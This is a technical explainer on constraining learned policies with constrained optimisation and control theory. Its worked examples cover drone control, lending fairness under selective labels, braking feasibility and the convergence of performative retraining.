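# Keeping learned policies within safety and fairness limits using constrained optimisation and control theory

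## How a learned policy changes the data it learns from

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A learned policy is one that a training algorithm fits to data. For example, a bank might fit a lending rule to past repayments, or an engineer might fit a drone's controller to recorded flights. Once the policy is in use, its actions change the situations it meets next, and often the data its owners later use to retrain it. Two fields of mathematics help keep such a policy within safety or fairness limits. Constrained optimisation is the study of finding the best choice within a stated limit, and control theory is the study of systems with feedback, whose outputs return as inputs.

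A lender might score each applicant and make the loan if the score clears a cutoff. It then finds out whether an applicant repays only if it made the loan. Researchers call outcomes recorded this way selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives hiring as another case, since an employer sees job performance only for the candidates it hires.

A drone's controller measures many times a second how far the drone has drifted from its planned path and commands a correction. The log holds only the flights that this controller has flown. If the controller avoids steep turns in high wind, the log contains none, and an engineer who retrains on it has no evidence about them. *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, a Berkeley thesis, treats lending and physical control together because both apply methods designed for fixed datasets to settings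 with feedback, where the usual guarantees may not hold.

### Terms and notation

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers use different words for much the same things. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sets out a common vocabulary for both, with time running in steps $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. The notation here is a slightly simplified version of theirs.

| Term | Meaning | Notation | Example |
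|---|---|---|---|
| State | What describes the system at this moment | $x_k$ | An applicant's credit score; the drone's distance from its path |
| Action | What the system does at this step | $u_k$ | Accept or reject; a steering correction |
| Policy | The rule from state to action | $u_k = \pi(x_k)$ | "Accept scores of 5 and above" |
| Dynamics | The rule by which state and action determine the next state, possibly with chance $w_k$ | $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$ | Repayment raises a credit score |
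| Closed loop | The dynamics with the policy choosing every action | $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k), w_k)$ | The drone in flight under its own controller |
| Constraint | A quantity that must not exceed a threshold | $c(x_k, u_k) \le 0$ | Distance from the path minus 2 metres |
| Stability | After a small disturbance the system stays near, or returns to, its operating point $x^*$ | $x_0$ near $x^*$ implies $x_k$ near $x^*$ for all $k$ | A gust pushes the drone and it comes back |
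| Invariant set | A set of states that the system never leaves once inside | $x_k \in S$ implies $x_{k+1} \in S$ | A corridor that the drone cannot drift out of |

Stability and safety are separate requirements. A drone that converges to a path through a wall is stable but unsafe. Invariant sets are useful because they reduce a claim about all future time to a claim about one step. If every state in $S$ satisfies the constraint and no single step can take the drone out of $S$, then a drone that starts in $S$ will always satisfy the constraint.

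### The fast loop and the slow loop

The closed loop in the table runs from one step to the next. Each action moves the state, and the policy then acts on the new state. This is the fast loop. The slow loop runs from one version of the policy to the next. The owner deploys a policy with parameters $\theta_t$, collects data while it is in use, and fits the next version to that data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)).$$

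Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of data that arrives under $\theta_t$, and Risk is a model's average loss, or error, on a given distribution.

A lending decision can change both the applicant and the next model, and the two effects are easy to confuse. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision affects. In a feature feedback loop, the decision changes the applicant, as when repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. In an ML model feedback loop, the decision changes the next model by determining whether the applicant's record enters the training set.

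Either loop can exist alone. If the lender never retrains, its customers' scores still change under the fixed rule. If its customers borrow only once, their later scores do not matter to the lender, but their repayments still shape the next model. "Fast" is relative, since a drone completes its fast loop many times a second while a borrower may take years to repay. When both loops exist, the fast one feeds the slow one, because $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ includes what the fast loop has produced after running for a while under $\theta_t$.

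### Why a test on fixed data can mislead

Developers usually test a model on data they held back from training. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of models that influence what they predict, give an identity that shows what such a test leaves out. Let $\phi$ be the old model, under which the data came in, and $\theta$ the new one:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

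The held-out test estimates the first term on the right. The expression in brackets is the effect of deployment, and the old data in general contain no information about it.

In the fast loop the bracket can be large even when the new policy is nearly a copy of the old one. Reduce the drone's state to one number, its sideways distance $x_k$ from the path in metres. Suppose that without correction the distance grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, and that the controller pushes back in proportion to the distance:

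$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = -K x_k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_{k+1} = (1.2 - K)\,x_k.$$

A human pilot flies with $K = 0.22$, and the drone's distance from the path shrinks by 2% a step. An engineer trains a policy to imitate the pilot and gets $K = 0.18$. In the recorded flights the drone was never more than 10 centimetres off the path, so the policy's correction differs from the pilot's by at most 4 millimetres, and the policy passes its test. When the policy flies the drone, the distance grows by 2% a step. Starting from 10 centimetres, it reaches 72 centimetres after 100 steps and exceeds 2 metres at step 152, far beyond any distance in the recordings.

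*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates lending to people with credit scores from 1 to 10, where a higher score means a better chance of repaying. Repayment raises the score by one, default lowers it by one, and rejection leaves it unchanged. Suppose a lender accepts scores of 5 and above. Today's applicants may show a healthy acceptance rate and few defaults, but anyone who falls to 4 stays there, because the lender rejects them and rejection never changes a score. The scores 1 to 4 therefore form an invariant set. If default is possible at every score, people keep applying and nobody new arrives, then everyone eventually ends up in that set and the acceptance rate falls to zero.

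The slow loop can go wrong even when nobody's behaviour or score changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a simple population in which everybody would repay. Nine applicants in ten have the feature value $x = -1$, and the rest have $x = 1$. The model estimates the chance of repayment as $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter $\theta$ can range from 0 to a maximum $B$, and the lender accepts an applicant whenever $\theta x \ge 0$.

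With repayment records for everybody, the best fit is $\theta = 0$, at which the lender accepts everyone. But if $\theta$ starts anywhere above zero, the lender rejects nine applicants in ten. Only the remaining tenth leave records, and all of them repay, so retraining on those records pushes $\theta$ up to $B$, as far from the right answer as the parameter range allows. With $B = 5$, the model estimates the rejected group's chance of repaying at below 1%, when it is actually 100%. The model still fits the lender's own records almost perfectly, so testing it on those records would not reveal the error.

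The drone's engineers face a related problem when they refit a model of the drone from its logs. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, points out that a model estimated while a machine is operating is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A new controller that performs better on that model may fall outside the range and make the real machine unstable.

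### What each field contributes

Constrained optimisation makes the limit part of the problem. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected performance of a policy, $C(\pi)$ for the quantity to be kept down and $d$ for its threshold. The task is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d.$$

The lender might maximise profit while keeping the difference between two groups' acceptance rates below five percentage points. Limits can also apply to averages, probabilities or every step. A solver returns the best policy for the limit exactly as written.

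That precision can cause problems. Suppose a designer wants the gentlest controller, the one with the smallest $K$, that keeps the drone within 2 metres of its path during a 50-step test flight starting 10 centimetres off the path. The answer is $K = 0.14$ to two decimal places. The distance then grows by 6% a step, reaching 1.84 metres at step 50 and passing 2 metres at step 52. The solution is still correct, because the designer's limit applies only to the 50 steps of the test flight.

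Control theory supplies the missing check without the need to simulate a long flight. The drone's distance from the path shrinks towards zero exactly when $|1.2 - K| < 1$, that is, for $K$ between 0.2 and 2.2. For any such $K$, the corridor of 2 metres either side of the path is an invariant set, meaning that a drone that starts inside it stays inside it. The check relies on the value 1.2 being accurate. If an unfamiliar payload changes it to 1.25, the pilot's setting of $K = 0.22$ no longer brings the drone back to the path.

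Brunke and colleagues describe the same trade-off between control theory and reinforcement learning. Control theory traditionally starts from a given model of the dynamics and gives guarantees under known conditions. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and reward, starts from data and adapts readily to new settings, but it gives up formal guarantees. Combining the two still requires assumptions, because any guarantee must come from structure the designer built into the problem.

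### A short history

Engineers have been building controllers that learn while they run since the 1950s. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace this work, called adaptive control, to autopilots for aircraft whose operating conditions varied too widely for one fixed setting. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, compares the aircraft's output with that of a reference model and moves each controller setting $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the error $e$:

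$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\, e\, \nabla_{\theta} e,$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. This is gradient descent, the procedure behind most neural-network training, running in flight. It could make the system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measured error. During the 1960s researchers began to derive the adjustment from a Lyapunov function instead, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves stability.

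On 15 November 1967 an X-15 research aircraft with a self-adjusting controller broke up in flight and its pilot died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident with loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. It is less clear how much the adaptation was to blame. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* focuses on how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics might together have produced the instability. NASA (2015) describes several failures, starting with an electrical fault. A motor in an onboard experiment arced at high altitude and disturbed the avionics, the pilot received conflicting information, and an oscillation in the control system then prevented the aircraft's pitch from recovering.

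The stronger case against early adaptive control came from mathematics. By the end of the 1970s several groups had proved their algorithms stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the proofs depended on knowing the exact order of the system's dynamics, which nobody knows for a real machine. One of the mechanisms of failure they found takes only a line of algebra. The controller changes a gain at a rate proportional to the product of a measured signal $w$ and the error $e$. Let a disturbance, mains hum for instance, put the same frequency $\omega$ into both, so that $w = b + c\sin\omega t$ and $e = a\sin\omega t$. Then

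$$w e = ab\sin\omega t + \tfrac{1}{2}ac - \tfrac{1}{2}ac\cos 2\omega t.$$

The sine and cosine terms average out over time, but the constant $\tfrac{1}{2}ac$ remains, so the gain drifts steadily until it excites fast dynamics that the designer left out of the model, and the system becomes unstable. The original proofs were algebraically correct, but real machines did not meet their conditions. Looking back in 2005, Anderson still thought practitioners were justified in distrusting the technology.

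In the 1980s, some researchers fixed the problem by changing the adjustment rule, and others relied on persistent excitation, meaning commands varied enough to reveal the system's parameters. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the Soviet engineer Feldbaum had described the underlying conflict in 1960: a controller has to probe a system to learn about it but be cautious to keep it steady, and too much of either interferes with the other. The lender can probe by making some loans against its model's recommendation.

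From 2006 to 2008, NASA flew a controller with a neural network that learned in flight. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the controller raised concern about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In the Learn-to-Fly tests described in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021), an aircraft estimated its own dynamics in the air using deliberate test inputs. In some flights, engineers destabilised the pitch axis just as learning began. The aircraft became hard to fly by hand, but the onboard estimator quickly detected the instability and the control law changed its gain to compensate.

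The optimisation side developed separately. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Work on adding constraints to it goes back at least to Kallenberg in 1983 and Ross in 1985. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gave a unified treatment, for finite state spaces, of minimising one quantity, such as delay, subject to limits on others.

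Neural-network policies needed approximate methods. Uchibe and Doya had proposed one in 2007, but Achiam and colleagues noted in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that it could not prevent a policy from becoming unsafe. Their algorithm became a reference point for safe reinforcement learning. Each update involves inverting a very large matrix, and the method in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) was designed to remove that burden. Brunke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the safe reinforcement learning literature had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years.

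Economists studied the slow loop before machine learning researchers did. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it forecasts and so makes itself wrong. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true after publication, provided the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Machine learning researchers continued to assume that models could not influence the data until Perdomo and colleagues (2020) included this influence in the theory in *Performative Prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the resulting field as a search for models that work well on the distribution they induce.

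A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. This differs from the drone's stability and does not make a model safe or fair. Such a model may not exist when decisions depend on a cutoff, as the lender's do, because a small change to the model can then change the data abruptly. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes this difficulty.

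### The order of the work

To keep a learned policy within a limit, an engineer first writes the limit as a quantity and a threshold. The engineer then checks whether repeated retraining settles, and where, since a new version may violate a limit that the previous one respected. After training the policy under the constraint, the engineer tries to prove that the closed loop stays inside a safe region, or adds a filter that corrects dangerous actions before the machine carries them out. The last step is to certify the policy with a bound on the chance or size of a violation, estimated from data that the policy helped to produce. Decisions about people, Meta's housing advertisements and language models need the same steps, but their dynamics are far harder to write down than those of a drone whose state is a single number.

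## Stating the safety or fairness limit

A requirement that a drone stay within 2 metres of its path can apply at every step, on average over a flight, or on all but a few flights. Each reading can produce a different policy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulas in use. The table below gives three of the most common, plus a long-run average for systems that run indefinitely.

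Let $g_k \ge 0$ be the cost at step $k$. For the drone, $g_k$ is 1 if the drone is more than 2 metres off its path and 0 otherwise, so the total cost of a flight is its number of violations. An episode is one complete run, here a flight of $T$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later costs count for less.

| Limit | Formula | Meaning for the drone |
|---|---|---|
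| Expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k g_k\big] \le d$ | With $\gamma = 1$, at most $d$ violations per flight, averaged over flights |
| Every step | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\,c(x_k,u_k)\le 0\,] = 1$ for all $k$ | The drone never leaves the corridor |
| Probability of any violation | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\,c(x_k,u_k)>0 \text{ for some } k\,] \le \delta$ | At most a share $\delta$ of flights leave the corridor |
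| Long-run average | $\lim_{T\to\infty}\tfrac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} g_k\big] \le d$ | Over unlimited flying time, the drone spends at most a share $d$ of it outside |

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) maximises expected reward under limits of the expected cumulative kind.

### How the limits differ

Suppose that a flight lasts 100 steps, and compare three policies.

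| Policy | Expected violations per flight | Flights with any violation |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1% of flights are outside the corridor for all 100 steps | 1 | 1% |
| B: every flight is outside for one step | 1 | 100% |
| C: 2% of flights are outside for one step | 0.02 | 2% |

A limit of one expected violation per flight permits all three policies, although policy A sends one flight in a hundred outside the corridor from start to finish. A 1% limit on the chance of any violation permits A but rules out C, even though C has a fiftieth as many violations as A. A limit that applies at every step rules out all three.

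The expected number of violations is never smaller than the chance of at least one, so a designer who wants that chance below 1% can limit the expected number to 0.01. This limit is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since it rules out policy A. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this result for discounted costs. They used the cumulative form to train a humanoid robot and a drone because learning tended to stall with the probability form. They suspect that the probability form's signal is too sparse, because each episode yields only a single yes or no.

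A limit on probability can also make deliberate violations worthwhile. A flight that leaves the corridor counts as unsafe however long it stays out, so a controller can let the permitted share of flights leave it to save fuel or time. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) found this in simulation. In one environment, the standard method's average cost was 0.96 for unsafe runs and 16.38 for safe runs. The overall average of 9.84 implies that about 42% of runs were unsafe. The paper's alternative optimises only the cost of safe runs, so a violation no longer improves the score. The average cost of unsafe runs then rose to 6.85, while that of safe runs stayed about the same.

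Cumulative limits suit resources that run down, such as battery charge. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. Limiting the expected total works poorly here, because a car that averages 45 kWh per trip on a 50 kWh battery can still run out on a cold day. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a total limit that must hold on every trip into a limit at every step. Let $g_k$ be the energy used in step $k$ and $b_k$ the energy left before it, with $b_0 = 50$ and $b_{k+1} = b_k - g_k$. The limit at each step is then $g_k \le b_k$, so a car that has used 38 kWh may use at most 12 kWh on the next leg. The designer has to include the remaining charge in the state so that the policy can depend on it.

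*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that never stops and must minimise average power while keeping average delay within a bound. The paper points out that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce a limit on long-run average cost. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy has a cost of 0 at each of the first 50 steps and 1 at every later step. Its discounted total is $0.9^{50}/0.1 \approx 0.05$ out of a possible 10, but its long-run average is 1, the worst possible. The average has the opposite weakness, since a thousand violations at the start do not change it.

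Stricter limits usually reduce performance. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives an example in which the best policy earns a reward of 0 when the limit applies at every step, while a policy can earn 1/2 when the limit applies to the expected total.

### Fairness limits on decisions and on outcomes

Demographic parity requires two groups' acceptance rates, $a_A$ and $a_B$, to differ by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$, so that $|a_A - a_B| \le \varepsilon$. A lender sets both rates through its cutoffs, so it can meet this limit in a single round. The groups' qualification rates, $q_A$ and $q_B$, are the shares of each group that would repay. Decisions made this round can affect the difference between these rates only from the next round on, because the dynamics determine next round's rates from the current rates and decisions.

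Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group A 60 would repay and in group B 40 would, so the qualification gap is 20 percentage points. The lender ranks applicants perfectly and accepts 50 from each group, so the acceptance gap is zero. All 50 borrowers in group A would repay, but 10 of the 50 in group B would not. If the loans pay for training that enables 3 of those 10 to repay in future, group B's qualification rate rises to 43% and the qualification gap narrows to 17 points. If instead the 10 defaults cost 3 co-signers in group B their savings, and they can no longer repay loans themselves, the rate falls to 37% and the gap widens to 23 points.

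The lender made the same decisions in both cases and satisfied demographic parity exactly. A limit on the qualification gap therefore has to refer to a future round, and enforcing it requires a model of how people respond. Without such a model, a rule that equalises acceptance rates in each round can harm the group it is meant to help.

The choice between a limit at every step and a limit on the average also matters for fairness. If group A's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher than group B's one year and 10 points lower the next, the average difference is zero, but the lender has broken a 5-point limit in both years.

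### Feasible states and feasible regions

A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a rate $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ of road to stop. At 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s every second, it needs 40 metres. If a wall is 30 metres ahead, the car has not yet broken any limit but cannot avoid doing so. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at 10 m/s.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states in which a policy can satisfy the constraint for now from states in which it can keep satisfying it forever. A one-second check would classify the car at 30 metres as safe, because after a second of full braking it is still 12.5 metres from the wall. But it is then travelling at 15 m/s and hits the wall one second later. In the paper's simulated braking task, a planner with a five-step horizon did not brake fully until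 a violation was unavoidable.

The maximum feasible region contains exactly the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint at every future step. With $s$ as the distance to the wall, the car's region is

$$F(s, v) = \frac{v^2}{10} - s \le 0.$$

At 30 metres this allows a speed of up to 17.3 m/s. Under full braking, $v^2/10$ and $s$ fall by the same amount, so $F$ does not change and a car that starts in the region stays there. Control engineers call a region a control invariant set if, from every state in it, some action keeps the system inside.

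A particular policy may have a smaller feasible region than the system as a whole. If a policy never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. With only 60 metres available, the state is still feasible because harder braking would work, but this policy can't stop in time. Similarly, if every applicant's score has dropped to 4 or below, a lender that keeps a cutoff of 5 accepts no one and breaks any minimum acceptance rate, though it could meet the minimum by lowering the cutoff.

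One line of algebra gives the region for a car and a wall, but the region is hard to find for most systems. Yang and colleagues describe two approaches. If the system has only a few state variables and a model of its dynamics is available, an engineer can construct a control invariant set, which gives a strict guarantee but may leave out many safe states. Alternatively, a neural network can learn from experience which states lead to violations. This works in larger systems and without a model, and in theory it can recover the whole region, but errors in the network weaken the guarantee.

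### Slater's condition

A limit is feasible if at least one policy satisfies it. Many methods require a slightly stronger condition, called Slater's condition, under which some policy $\bar\pi$ must satisfy the limit with a margin, so that $C(\bar\pi) \le d - \zeta$ for some $\zeta > 0$. A lender that limits the acceptance gap to 5 points meets this condition, because accepting everyone gives a gap of zero. If the lender allows no gap, the condition fails, because the size of a gap cannot be negative.

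The condition matters because many training algorithms replace the limit with a price on violations, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that Slater's condition supports strong duality, which means that the priced problem has the same best value as the original, and that it keeps the best price finite. The bound follows in one step. Let $J^*$ be the best performance within the limit and $\lambda^*$ the best price. At that price no policy can score above $J^*$, including $\bar\pi$, so

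$$J(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\big(d - C(\bar\pi)\big) \le J^*, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{J^* - J(\bar\pi)}{\zeta}.$$

If the lender's best policy within the limit earns 10 million, and accepting everyone earns 8 million while staying 5 points inside the limit, the price of the limit is at most 0.4 million per point (the 2 million difference divided by 5). If accepting everyone leaves less room, the price can be much higher.

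Learning also takes more data when the room $\zeta$ is small. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study limits on long-run average cost, using samples from a simulator with costs between 0 and 1 per step. Meeting the limit to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Meeting it exactly multiplies that number by $1/\zeta^2$, which is 100 when $\zeta = 0.1$ and 10,000 when $\zeta = 0.01$. Their algorithm meets the limit exactly by aiming for a slightly tighter one. When there is little room, the tightening must be small, so the estimates must be more precise. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor in the worst case.

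Learning without Slater's condition is possible if some violation during learning is acceptable. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose cumulative violation over $T$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ when the constraints come from a fixed distribution, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. Cumulative violation here is the sum of each episode's excess over the limit, and later safe episodes don't reduce it. For example, under a limit of one violation per flight, three flights with 3, 0 and 0 violations meet the limit on average but have a total excess of 2.

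### When limits conflict

Limits that are each reasonable may be impossible to satisfy together. For example, a programme with money for 100 places cannot meet a rule that it serve at least 150 people. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) assumes that its two limits are compatible. When limits conflict, the designer has to loosen one or rank them by priority.

*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) loosens a limit until the gain from loosening it further equals the added cost. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which fine-tunes language models under a separate limit for each training example, uses a squared cost $\beta u^2$ for loosening by $u$. Suppose each extra point of tolerance earns the lender 0.4 million. With $\beta = 0.1$, the marginal cost $2\beta u$ reaches 0.4 at $u = 2$ points, and doubling $\beta$ halves the relaxation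 to 1 point. Loosening a limit this way makes sense when the designer chose the target, but it makes little sense when the limit is set by law or by a physical obstacle such as a wall.

Ranking the limits avoids having to set a penalty weight for the most important one. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) introduces TierCEM, a planner that samples many candidate paths and filters them by each limit in turn, starting with the highest-ranked. If a limit would eliminate every remaining candidate, the planner keeps those that break it least and ignores all lower-ranked limits. The researchers tested it on a navigation problem where the lane to the goal crosses a forbidden region, so reaching the goal means either leaving the lane or entering the region. They ran each method 20 times with the lane limit ranked higher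 and 20 times with the region limit ranked higher. The table combines each method's 40 runs.

| Method | Reached the goal | Broke the higher-ranked limit | Broke the lower-ranked limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM, with reaching the goal ranked first | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Equal weights on both limits | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| Separately tuned weights | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Satisfy all limits first, then pursue the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

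Tuned weights did as well as ranking, but the researchers had to replace them whenever the priorities changed. The planner that put all limits first stayed safe by never reaching the goal. TierCEM could stall in the same way when the goal came last in its ranking, so the designer must decide where to rank the task among the limits.

### Where to enforce the limit

Engineers can enforce a limit while training the policy, by proof, at run time or by testing.

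| Where | What it requires | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| During training | A measure of cost, and a simulator or data that resemble deployment | The limit holds approximately and on average, often only once training has converged |
| By proof | A model of the dynamics with a bound on its error, and a policy simple enough to analyse | The limit holds at every step from any start in a known region, as long as the model is accurate |
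| At run time | The current state, a model of what each action does next, and a feasible region | Every action carried out keeps the system in the region, whatever the policy proposed |
| By testing | Many independent runs under deployment conditions | With a stated confidence, the chance of a violation is below a stated level |

Guarantees from training can be very loose. *Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that one update can exceed a limit on discounted cost by at most

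$$\frac{\sqrt{2\rho}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\rho$ caps how far the update moves the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the most that one action from the new policy changes expected future cost, over all states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the bound is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing.

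Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, violations throughout training stay within a margin that depends on estimation error. They also give a formula for the number of episodes needed for each update. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, an allowed error of 0.1 and a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 per update, the formula gives about 440 million episodes. They acknowledge that their experiments used fewer episodes than the formula requires, and that the policies were safer in practice than the theory guarantees. Their drone kept a low violation rate throughout training and avoided moving obstacles in real flight.

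A safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions at run time, does not depend on how the policy learned, so it can stay in place when the engineer installs a new version of the policy, provided the machine has not changed. But the filter does not make the policy better at its task within the limit. Testing needs no model, but showing that violations are rare takes many runs. After 299 independent flights without a violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flights without a violation, and a retrained policy needs a new test.

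A lender can enforce a limit on the acceptance gap at run time by adjusting its cutoffs before it sends out decisions, but it cannot enforce a limit on the qualification gap this way, because it sees that gap widen only after it has made the loans that caused the change.

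## Checking whether the loop settles, and where

A video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and promotes those with long predicted viewing times. Promotion increases viewing, so the platform trains each new model on viewing that the previous one helped to produce. An engineer who has to keep viewing within a limit needs to know whether the successive models approach a fixed model, and how much people watch once they do.

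### Retraining as a map from one model to the next

The slow loop fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced. This defines a map $G$ from one model to the next, with $\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t)$. A model is performatively stable when $G(\theta) = \theta$, meaning that retraining returns the same model.

The video platform comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Reduce it to a single video and a single number, the predicted viewing time $\theta$ in hours, and suppose that people actually watch for $0.3 + e\,\theta$ hours on average. They would watch for 0.3 hours whatever the prediction, and $e$ is the strength of the feedback. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average of the latest data, so

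$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.3 + e\,\theta_t.$$

The platform can also add a penalty $\delta\theta^2$ to the loss, which pulls predictions towards zero and changes the rule to $\theta_{t+1} = (0.3 + e\,\theta_t)/(1+\delta)$. Each loop in the table starts from a prediction of zero.

| Feedback | Penalty | Next four versions | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 0.5$ | none | 0.30, 0.45, 0.53, 0.56 | 0.6 |
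| $e = 1.2$ | none | 0.30, 0.66, 1.09, 1.61 | never |
| $e = 1.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the prediction exceeds 7 hours at the tenth retraining. The penalty in the third row cuts the slope of the map from 1.2 to 0.8, so the loop settles.

### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which depends on three quantities.

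| Quantity | Meaning | Value for the video, without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity $e$ | When the model's parameters change by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most $e$ | The feedback strength $e$ |
| Strong convexity $m$ | The loss curves upwards at least this steeply in every direction | 2 |
| Smoothness $L$ | When a data record moves by one unit, the gradient of the loss changes by at most $L$ | 2 |

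They measure the movement of a distribution by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that records have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. (Their symbols for the three quantities are $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. They also bound how fast the gradient changes with the model, but the argument below does not need that.)

Take two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Their data distributions differ by at most $e\|\theta-\theta'\|$. At $G(\theta')$, the best fit to the second distribution, the average gradient on that distribution is zero. Moving to the first distribution changes the average gradient by at most $Le\|\theta-\theta'\|$. With strong convexity $m$, a point with a gradient of size $g$ lies within $g/m$ of the minimum, and therefore

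$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{eL}{m}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If $e < m/L$, each retraining shrinks the distance between any two models by at least a fixed factor, so the loop converges to a single stable model from any start. The distance to that model falls at every step, so this distance is a Lyapunov function. For the video, the feedback $e$ is 1.2 and $m/L = 1$ without a penalty, so the condition fails. The penalty of 0.5 raises $m$ to 3 and leaves $L$ at 2, which raises $m/L$ to 1.5 and satisfies the condition.

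Convergence may still be too slow to be useful in practice. With $e = 0.5$, the prediction comes within 0.01 of its stable value after six retrainings. With $e = 0.95$, the stable value is 6 hours, and getting within 0.01 of it takes 125 retrainings, or more than ten years of monthly updates.

For a lender, $e$ is larger when applicants can more easily change what the model measures. Perdomo and colleagues simulate applicants who alter features such as their number of open credit lines, where the effort required grows with the square of the change. Each applicant shifts those features by $-e\theta$. A lender rarely knows $e$ before deployment.

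Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem fails if any of its assumptions is dropped. For instance, let the loss be $y\,\theta$ with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and let deploying $\theta_t$ produce the outcome $y = e\,\theta_t$. This loss is linear in $\theta$, so it has no curvature. It is lowest at $\theta = -1$ when the outcome is positive and at $\theta = 1$ when the outcome is negative, so the model flips between the two forever, however small $e$ is. These are worst cases, though, and a particular loop may settle even if it fails the condition.

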